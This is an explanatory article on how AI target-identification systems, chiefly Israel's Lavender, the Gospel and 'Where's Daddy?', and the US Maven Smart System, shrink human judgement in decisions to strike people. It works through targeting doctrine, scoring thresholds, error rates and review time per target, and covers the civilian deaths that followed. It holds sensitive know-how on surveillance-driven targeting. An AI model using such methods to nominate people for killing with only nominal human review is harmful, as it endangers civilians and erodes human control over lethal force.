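# How AI target identification reduces human judgement in decisions to kill

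## How armed forces decide whom to strike

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose whom and what to attack, and with which weapon. Before anyone fires, analysts gather intelligence, staff officers compile lists, lawyers advise, and a commander approves. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, to sift surveillance data and recommend targets. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track thousands of possible targets before a war begins. It also reports that the United States manages its targeting through the Maven Smart System, a platform that automates parts of the work. A person usually still approves each attack, or at least the list of targets.

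AI target identification can reduce human judgement even when a person still signs off on each strike. Human judgement here means a person's own weighing of the evidence and the reasons for a strike, with enough time, information and power to refuse it. A sign-off without the time, information or power to change the outcome is nominal approval. Genuine judgement and nominal approval look the same in a log file, so telling them apart requires knowing what work normally goes into an approval. For this reason, Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, put actual military targeting practice at the core of any analysis of human control over weapons.

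### One suspected fighter, step by step

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Countries divide it differently. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for operations that combine several services, has six phases, which often overlap. Suppose the target is a man whom analysts suspect of leading a cell of fighters.

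The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, makes some targeting decisions before anyone has identified a particular person as a target. The commander issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, how staff must identify them and what troops may do to them. The commander also decides who holds strike authority, the power to approve an attack, and may delegate parts of it.

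Analysts then open an electronic folder on the man and add whatever intelligence they have, such as intercepted calls, imagery and informants' reports. They try to establish what he does for the enemy and whether attacking him would serve the commander's aims. He can join the list of candidate targets only once the folder meets set standards, so the process should stop here if they have too little evidence.

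A commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet a target's folder, which means checking that it describes the target's function correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target", so the commander can go ahead even if the agencies say the case is doubtful.

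Validation is more decisive, because a candidate who fails it does not reach the joint target list. A board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force). A separate no-strike list protects sites such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The commander and staff must consult military lawyers, but the commander remains ultimately responsible for validating a target.

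The two most important legal rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose that protection. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It protects a lawful target's family and neighbours.

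Trained and certified staff estimate the harm that each weapon under consideration would do to people around the target. Their estimate can change how a strike is carried out without cancelling it. In an example from lecture slides by Van Hoofstat (2018), the expected casualties from striking a headquarters were apparently 250 by day and 12 by night, so the instruction was "Night time attack only". Under American doctrine, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president if the expected harm exceeds a level set for the region. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". According to Tollast and colleagues, someone with the authority to do so must accept the remaining risk to civilians.

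Staff then merge the nominated targets into one draft list in order of priority, which the commander approves, rejects or amends. A single decision could therefore cover many targets long before the present generation of AI. This arrangement is defensible because other people have already examined each target, and the commander's approval is only about as reliable as their work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective.

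A unit then plans the strike and carries it out. Its members must confirm that the man in view is the man on the list. Up to and during the attack, they keep checking for changes on the ground that could affect the decision, and they can still call the strike off. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. If the strike hit the wrong person, this assessment can help prevent the same mistake in later strikes, provided analysts discover the error and trace its cause.

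Only a few of the people in this sequence can stop a strike by themselves: the commander, those to whom the commander has delegated validation or approval, and the unit that carries out the strike. Analysts, vetting agencies, lawyers and the staff who estimate civilian harm mostly have to persuade one of them. Most of the protection in the cycle depends on information reaching someone who has time to consider it, so a faster cycle can weaken that protection even if every step remains.

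### Planned and fast-moving strikes

The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, in which staff identify and locate a target days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's identity and exact position. The "target" step includes validation, the legal check, the estimate of civilian harm, the choice of weapon and the approval.

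The same general standards apply to both on paper, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff may know less about a fast-moving target before a strike. They also expect that sometimes the aircraft that detects a target will be armed, and its crew will move from finding to firing "with a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

Many strikes on individuals combine the two kinds. The commander may have approved an attack on the suspected cell leader a week earlier without knowing where he would be. In the doctrine, the leader is an on-call target. When a sensor picks up someone who may be him, the team checks whether it is him, who else is nearby and which weapon is within reach. The team acts quickly and does not reconsider whether he should be on the list, so an error in his folder can go unnoticed.

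Counter-terrorism campaigns might produce one planned operation every few weeks and a few dynamic strikes a day, Tollast and colleagues write, while a large war between states might produce hundreds of targets a day. Some reports put the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, at nearly 900 strikes, or about 75 an hour. The campaign drew on decades of accumulated data, and staff can prepare targets long in advance, so this rate doesn't mean that each strike got less than a minute of thought. But target information goes out of date, and somebody has to check whether a building is still used for the same purpose as when its target folder was compiled. One European general wants to be able to identify 3,000 targets a day, which is about two a minute around the clock.

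### A known person or a pattern of behaviour

Armed forces kill some people they have identified by name, such as a cell leader, and others whose names they do not know but whose behaviour fits a pattern that planners associate with fighters. Writers on drone warfare call the first a personality strike and the second a signature strike. In a personality strike, the analysts may have the wrong man or be wrong about what he does. In a signature strike, they may have observed everything correctly and still be wrong, because civilians also travel in convoys, carry rifles and visit relatives who are commanders.

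Software blurs the line between personality strikes, which target identified individuals, and signature strikes, which target people because of their patterns of behaviour. It can name someone as a potential target because data on his daily life correlate with data on other suspects. Israel's Lavender system in Gaza is the best-known reported case. If the people he is compared with are themselves only suspects, any error about them carries over to everyone who resembles them.

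Studying patterns of life can help protect civilians. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes how the international force in Afghanistan began in 2009 to use surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in a place before acting there. The available data suggest that this and related measures reduced civilian casualties, apparently without making the missions less effective. The analysts were looking for reasons to hold back, whereas a system built to produce targets uses similar observations to find reasons to go ahead.

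### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Public debate about AI in war has mostly been about "killer robots". Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software that advises people during the targeting cycle has received less attention.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that this broad definition includes the close-in guns that most navies have used against incoming missiles for decades, as well as many loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until they find a target).

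A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. This distinction is useful because a program that sorts drone footage affects what an analyst looks at, while one that nominates a person as a target gives the analyst a conclusion to accept or reject.

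Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, set the two families side by side for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their main contrasts are these:

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Carrying out the attack | Developing targets, carrying out the attack, assessing the result |
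| Role | Executes a decision that people made in general terms beforehand | Gives information to a person, who makes the particular decision |
| How an error becomes harm | Directly: a false identification can lead straight to an attack | Indirectly: a person has to believe the error and act on it |
| When people make the legal assessment | Before they activate the weapon | While they work with the system's outputs |
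| Main worry about the human | Cannot foresee or control what the weapon will do | Relies on the output too much |

The whole safety case for decision support is that the system's errors cause harm only if a person acts on them. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the software may help that person by reading more material than any analyst could and freeing people for harder thinking. Some commentators also expect it to improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. But the person is a safeguard only if they can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. Speed makes this harder, as does automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Blanchard and Bruun argue that, at worst, the operator exercises "only nominal oversight" and the system becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon.

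A system's category depends partly on how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence missile uses the same hardware in two modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. The connection between the system and the weapon also matters. When a recommendation appears on a standalone screen, somebody has to pass the order along, which creates a pause that is lost if the recommendation cues the weapon automatically.

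Soldiers and diplomats often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" that runs from detection to attack. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it attacks, as a Patriot does in manual mode. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person intervenes, as a Patriot does in auto-fire mode when an operator is watching and able to override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack and nobody can stop it.

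These labels are useful for describing weapons but much less informative about decision support, because they cover only the last step, between selecting a target and firing. An officer is "in the loop" whether they spend a morning studying one target's folder or approve forty names in the same time without opening any of the folders.

### Four measures of human judgement

Four other facts about an approval are more informative than its place in the loop. They apply at every step of the cycle, not only the last, which is consistent with CNA's prediction that human control over autonomous weapons will be most effective when people exercise it throughout the targeting process.

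Time per decision is the time people spend examining the case for one strike. JAPCC, NATO's air-power research centre, argues for full digitisation in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* because it could raise the alliance's targeting capacity more than tenfold without more human targeteers. If the same people handle ten times as many targets in the same hours, the average human time for each falls to a tenth. Some of that time can be cut without reducing judgement, such as time spent copying coordinates from one database into another. The measure should count only the minutes in which someone weighs evidence, which are harder to shorten. Tollast and colleagues objected to a principle adopted by the team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The UK Defence Journal reported their argument that legal and ethical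 checks can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object.

Independent evidence is what the person approving a strike knows about the target from sources other than the AI system that recommended it. Ordinary targeting already depends on such evidence. An intercepted signal may not be enough to authorise a strike, since the enemy can broadcast false ones, so targeting staff ask for a different kind of sensor to confirm the target. Those sensors are scarce, and in a large war many staffs will want them at once. Without a second source, the approver can check little more than whether the recommendation is consistent with itself.

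A reviewer has real power to refuse a target if the refusal is binding and the reviewer can make it without undue pressure or burden. In the American targeting cycle, vetting agencies can raise informed, expert objections that have no effect. An officer with the formal right to reject a target may seldom use it because superiors want a certain number of strikes, or because each rejection requires a written justification while each approval takes only a click. Refusal rates alone do not show whether reviewers have real power to refuse, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may be receiving excellent recommendations or may have no real choice.

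Only some of the people who take part in an attack can stop it by refusing to agree. Tollast and colleagues report that digital platforms reduce the staff needed for targeting because many tasks become automatic or redundant. Some of the staff who leave only moved data around. Others could have noticed that a target folder was out of date or said that something in it looked wrong, and a colleague with a veto might have listened. However, extra signatures add little when everyone who signs has read the same summary on the same screen.

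## How software turns surveillance data into a list of people

Lavender is the best-documented example of software that nominates people as targets. Israeli intelligence officers used it in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. The main public account is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published with its sister site Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects much of what the officers said, including their description of what Lavender is.

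According to the officers, the demand for names came first. In earlier wars the IDF bombed people in their own homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to "incriminate" each one, which meant cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding his address and establishing when he was at home. Staff could do this for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, however junior. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them. The army now wanted tens of thousands of names, far more than its staff could compile by hand.

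Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name in 2021 that described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book included a short guide to building a "target machine", which Lavender closely resembles.

### From known fighters to a score for everyone

Target identification software works from surveillance data. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak list phone locations, call records, video, payments, drone footage and family ties among the data that Israel holds on people in Gaza. Lavender drew on data about most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. Software misinterprets some of this data. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and that Unit 8200's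 software could not tell whether a conversation was about the fruit or a bomb.

Engineers also need examples to train the software. An ordinary classifier trains on labelled examples of both categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Israeli intelligence had files on some known fighters but probably no comparable list of confirmed civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this problem because it needs confirmed examples of only one group. Human Rights Watch (2024) found the method in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Rehak, a computer scientist, also describes Lavender as using positive-unlabelled learning.

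The algorithm compares the known fighters with everyone else and picks out characteristics that are more common among the fighters. It then scores each remaining person by how closely they match. From these data, engineers can directly estimate only how likely a person with these characteristics is to be on the list of known fighters. To get the chance that he is a fighter, they have to divide that probability by the share of all fighters who are on the list. If a man has a 5% chance of being on the list, his chance of being a fighter is 50% if the list includes one fighter in ten, but 25% if it includes one in five. Nobody can look up the right share, because it depends on how many unknown fighters there are.

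The division also works only if the known fighters are typical of the unknown ones. In Gaza they probably were not, since Israel had tracked senior members much more closely than junior ones, and a commander's calls and contacts presumably look different from those of a man who guards a tunnel. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, identified a related gap in its review of the 2021 war. Analysts had discarded the intelligence on candidates they rejected, so the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, had data on targets but none on non-targets.

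Someone must also decide who counts as a fighter in the training data. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. The software therefore searched partly for the communication patterns of rescue workers, which made it more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns. A stricter team would still have faced hard cases, such as a man who left Hamas years ago or one who helps it without a salary. An officer who sees only the final score can't tell how the team classified such people.

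The characteristics, which engineers call features, stand in for membership. Sariel's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. He wrote that people choose the first features and the machine later identifies more by itself. People familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that factors like these raised a person's Lavender score, as did being named in Hamas files.

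Some of these features are much stronger evidence than others. A name in Hamas's own files is fairly direct evidence. Frequent changes of address are weaker evidence in wartime than they might have been in peacetime, because by late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, according to UN figures. Nobody outside the IDF knows whether its engineers adjusted for this. Human Rights Watch objects that the criteria come from an algorithm and have no basis in the law of war, and that nobody can properly scrutinise them.

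The software gives almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Rehak describes the score as a statistical likeness to the known cases, converted to a scale. A score of 80 therefore does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of being a fighter. To find out whether four out of five people with that score are fighters, someone has to check a sample of them against other evidence.

### Choosing the threshold

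To turn a ranking of the whole population into a list of suspects, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system marks a person as a suspected fighter. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom +972 calls "Col. Yoav", described this step in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the decisions in the end.

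The threshold for attacking a target changed during the war. "B.", a senior officer who used Lavender, said that officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring ones "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. That figure, often repeated in press reports, is not an estimate of the number of fighters. According to B., the total changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative, and when officers broadened the definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

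The numbers in this example are invented to show the effect of the threshold and are not estimates for Gaza. Suppose a territory has 600,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a strict threshold, the software marks 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the other men. At a looser threshold, it marks 95% of the fighters and 3% of the other men.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
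| Fighters marked | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Other men marked | 5,700 | 17,100 |
| Names on the list | 32,700 | 45,600 |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 83% | 63% |

Precision is the share of people marked by a system who really belong to the group sought. If *p* is the fighters' share of the population, *r* the share of fighters whom the system marks and *f* the share of other men whom it marks, then:

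precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.05. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds tiny, but it applies to 570,000 men, 19 times the number of fighters.

The looser threshold adds 12,900 names to the list, and only 1,500 of them, about 12%, are fighters. The whole list is still 63% fighters, but an officer who lowers the threshold when the high-scoring targets have run out is ordering strikes on men from the added names.

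Overall accuracy can also be a misleading statistic. At the strict threshold, the software classifies 591,300 of the 600,000 men correctly, so its developers could truthfully call it 98.6% accurate. But a program that marked nobody would be 95% accurate, because 95% of the men are not fighters.

A loose definition of "fighter" can do more damage than a loose threshold. Suppose that 15,000 of the 30,000 "fighters" are police officers and rescue workers whom the engineers counted as operatives, and that the software finds both halves equally well. The strict list still has 32,700 names, but only 13,500 of them (41%) are fighters. If the engineers checked the list using their own definition, they would still get 83%.

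### What the reported 10% error rate measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, +972 reported, and the army then gave blanket approval to use its lists. The 10% error rate means that about one in ten of the people marked at that time should not have been on the list. Even if the sample had only 300 names, chance would move the result by only about three percentage points either way.

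It is less clear what the staff were checking for. +972 takes the result to mean that 10% of those marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. But Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and ministry workers. If the checkers counted these people as correct identifications, more than 10% of those marked were not fighters.

The 90% figure also can't describe every list that Lavender produced, because the threshold kept changing. At 90% precision, 33,300 of the 37,000 people marked at the peak would have been members. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate armed group, so 33,300 is possible. But unless the estimate was much too low, the system would have had to find almost every member of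 both groups. More likely, precision was below 90% when the list was longest, or officers were using a broad definition of membership.

The sample measured whether the people Lavender marked belonged to Hamas. It could not show how many fighters Lavender missed. It also could not show whether a bomb would reach the right person, because the phone number or address in a correctly identified member's file could be out of date.

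B. defended the statistical approach, saying that he trusted it far more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago" and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement, and nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process, so Lavender may have been no less accurate per name. But the army had used the manual process for a few dozen senior commanders. An error rate of 10% would mean five wrong men on a list of 50, and 3,700 on a list of 37,000. Another officer who defended the lists accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people, because he did not think junior militants were worth an analyst's time.

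### From a name to a home

Before the air force can bomb someone, it needs to know where he is. The officers told +972 that the army's surveillance systems could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a private house. This made homes easier to find than the places where fighters met or trained. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", then detected when a marked person came home.

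An officer copied names from Lavender's lists into the tracking program, which followed thousands of people at once. When one of them appeared to enter his family's house, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. In the first two weeks of the war, the army entered several thousand names, including all members of Hamas's special forces unit and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the army later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

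"Where's Daddy?" reportedly located people by their phones, so it could mistake a phone's new user for its previous one. If a fighter gives his phone to his older brother, the number is still linked to the fighter in the army's files, and when the brother goes home in the evening, the program reports that the fighter has come home. "That person will be bombed in his house with his family," B. said of such cases, which he believed made up most of Lavender's mistakes. The same thing can happen to someone who buys an operative's old phone second-hand. Lavender also sometimes marked people with the same name and nickname as an operative.

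A person's record in these systems is a set of data that the software attributes to one man. Errors in the attribution compound errors in the score. If 90% of the men on a list are fighters, and one phone in ten (an invented figure) has passed to somebody else, at the same rate for fighters and non-fighters, only 81% of the alerts will concern a fighter who is carrying his own phone. The true rate in Gaza is unknown, but it was probably high, because people lost phones, lent them to relatives and replaced them as they fled.

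Locating the phone introduces further error. Human Rights Watch warns that neither of the usual methods, cell towers or GPS data, is precise enough alone for such attacks. Power cuts and damage to Gaza's telephone network made cell-tower estimates less accurate. Time also passes between an alert and a strike. On several occasions, bombs hit a house after the target had left, because officers had not checked in real time.

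The army may have had a way to catch some of these mistakes. A soldier told The Washington Post that the IDF obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with existing pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate to him. This check could reveal that the man in the house was the fighter's brother. Some of the soldiers worried that the man in the database was no longer an active member, which facial recognition could not detect.

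Precision measures accuracy only among the people on the list, and most of those killed in a strike on a family home may not be on it. An officer identified as "A." gave the example of one operative at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. According to UN figures cited by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half, came from 1,340 families. Even with an error-free list, the army would have killed many civilians if it attacked each man at home.

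### How the Gospel differs

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack. +972's 2023 investigation divides the IDF's targets in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected operatives, and "power targets". Power targets are tower blocks, universities, banks and government buildings, which the IDF attacked partly to put pressure on Hamas by shocking the population. According to Human Rights Watch, the Gospel recommends targets in all four groups. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but much less information is available about this system.

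For some targets, the Gospel's task is easier than Lavender's. Engineers trained one image-recognition algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. According to a former officer who spoke to The Washington Post, the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst can check the result by looking at the same photograph or sending a drone to take another, but a photograph can't show whether someone is a member of Hamas.

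The advantage disappears when a building becomes a target because of someone who lives or works there. A recommendation to attack a suspected operative's home is only as good as the evidence that he is an operative. The criteria for other buildings could also be very broad. A former intelligence official told +972 that there was something of Hamas in every building in Gaza, and that anyone who wanted to turn a tower block into a target could therefore find a way.

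Press accounts differ on how Lavender and the Gospel are related. +972 describes them as separate systems, with Lavender identifying people and the Gospel identifying buildings. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that combines the estimates of many algorithms and lets analysts search them. If the Post is right, an error in a Lavender score could also lead to a recommendation about a building.

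The increase in speed is easier to establish, because Israeli commanders have boasted about it. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until 2023, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets. It had attacked at most 6,231 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets with military value during that war.

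Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. He recounts that about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, which supports the view that AI supplied targets the army lacked. But Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Without software to supply more targets, the army might have bombed less, or bombed without a list.

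Newer Israeli systems do some of this work on the aircraft. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz, citing internal IDF documents, reported in 2026 that a system called Server in the Sky runs on computers inside Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets in the drone's camera and sensor data and determines whether to send the information to commanders or troops. The IDF used these drones extensively over Gaza and later flew drones with the same capabilities over Iran. The system classifies what the drone's sensors pick up, so it does not replace Lavender's search through years of phone records.

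### How reliable the accounts are

The six officers who spoke to +972 had all worked with AI target generation during the war. One of them, B., trusted the system, and another defended the lists. Their anonymity is understandable, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, but it prevents outsiders from questioning them. The Guardian's report on Lavender does not independently confirm the officers' accounts, because +972 shared those accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

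The Washington Post's investigation is better corroboration. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, and three people familiar with the systems described Lavender's scores. Some of these sources may also have spoken to +972. The Post's sources describe some checks as much longer than those in +972's account, which suggests practice varied between units. The lecture and the presentation by Unit 8200's staff confirm the basic method of ranking people by their likeness to known militants. The figures of 37,000 people and a 10% error rate depend on the officers who spoke to +972. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for the Royal United Services Institute, cautions that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives outsiders full access to its systems.

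+972's sources also disagree about dates. One officer, "E.", said the army bombed junior militants on a mass scale for no more than the first two weeks of the war. Others said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in and began tracking everyone on them some weeks later. If E. is right, the army may have bombed far fewer people from the full list than the 37,000 on it. The sources said that by April 2024 the IDF had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were damaged or destroyed.

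In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor describe their September 2026 documentary, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The title is the IDF's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film adds witnesses, but it is not fully independent of the earlier investigations because Abraham also reports for +972. Israel responded with a ten-page document, according to *A genocide from the inside* (Manning, 2026), and disputes the film's claim that commanders accepted up to 500 civilian deaths for one high-profile target.

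The IDF gave its fullest account of Lavender in a reply to the Guardian, which said the system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Stop Saying “AI”* reports that Israel has also played Lavender down as little more than an Excel sheet.

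The IDF's denial that it has any system that makes such predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an IDF officer described a tool that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. That tool could be different from Lavender, but the denial covered any such system. The statement that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives is more plausible and fits the officers' accounts. A score cannot confirm that anyone is a fighter, and the IDF's directives leave that to an analyst. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the analyst often checked only that the target was a man.

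## From judging each person to approving a list

The time that people can spend on each target depends on how many reviewers there are, how long they work and how many targets they receive:

seconds per target = reviewers × working seconds / targets

Ten reviewers who each work ten hours have 100 hours between them. They can spend two hours on each of 50 targets, six minutes on each of 1,000, or 20 seconds on each of 18,000.

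These figures are upper limits, because nobody reviews targets for ten hours without a pause, and having two people agree on each target takes twice as much staff time. They are also averages. A reviewer can spend an hour on one doubtful case by spending less time on others, but only if the doubtful cases are easy to spot.

Software that proposes targets increases the number of targets but not the number of reviewers. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day would need 740 days to go through the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak if they spent two hours on each person, but just over two days if they spent 20 seconds.

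In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott made a similar calculation for the lawyers who advised on Israeli strikes. Israel's air force announced that it had bombed 3,600 targets in Gaza in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. An Israeli academic estimated that the responsible headquarters had at most 50 lawyers, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were working on targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had almost 17 minutes per target. Elliott found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that pace, especially in a country in shock.

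Seventeen minutes may be enough for a rocket launch site that analysts had validated before the war, and Elliott accepts that some of the targets were probably of this kind. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published reply that lawyers need not review every target and often can't in a large war. But he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and he recalled that his objections had several times prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. Skipping a lawyer's review therefore risks missing such mistakes, even if the law doesn't require the review.

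### The pace of American targeting

The best-known figure for how many people AI can replace in targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

Tech Brew later applied the figure of 20 people to the 2026 war in Iran, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, traces it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. In these exercises, soldiers started with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 20 people can keep up with the work, but it doesn't show how often they would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Many of the 2,000 probably spent their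 days moving data between systems, so the comparison also doesn't mean that each target got a hundredth of the thought.

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, while a staff of 2,000 would have two hours.

According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US command responsible for the Middle East, gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's number.

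Comparisons with earlier wars are less consistent. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is right, American forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven, and "tenfold" is an exaggeration.

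Most of the targets in Iran were objects, and every type on CENTCOM's list is a site, a vessel or a weapons system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These are easier to check than a person's membership of an armed group, so the campaign provides evidence about tempo but little about lists of people. But the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a strike on a school in Minab the same day reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence.

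Advance preparation explains only part of this pace. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning that forces engaged them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Staff can't have done much checking in advance for at least some of these.

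The time spent reviewing each target is much harder to establish. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former State Department official Steven Feldstein calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

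Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said that AI had helped compress processes from hours or days into seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving air force officer, cites this remark and an example in which AI reportedly cut the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That protects the aircrew and takes no decision away from anyone. Cooper's remark would be worrying only if strike approval were one of the processes that now take seconds, and he did not specify which ones he meant.

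The number of targets can still grow. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At that rate, ten reviewers each working ten hours a day would have 72 seconds per target. Manson also said that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding, although commanders still make the final decision.

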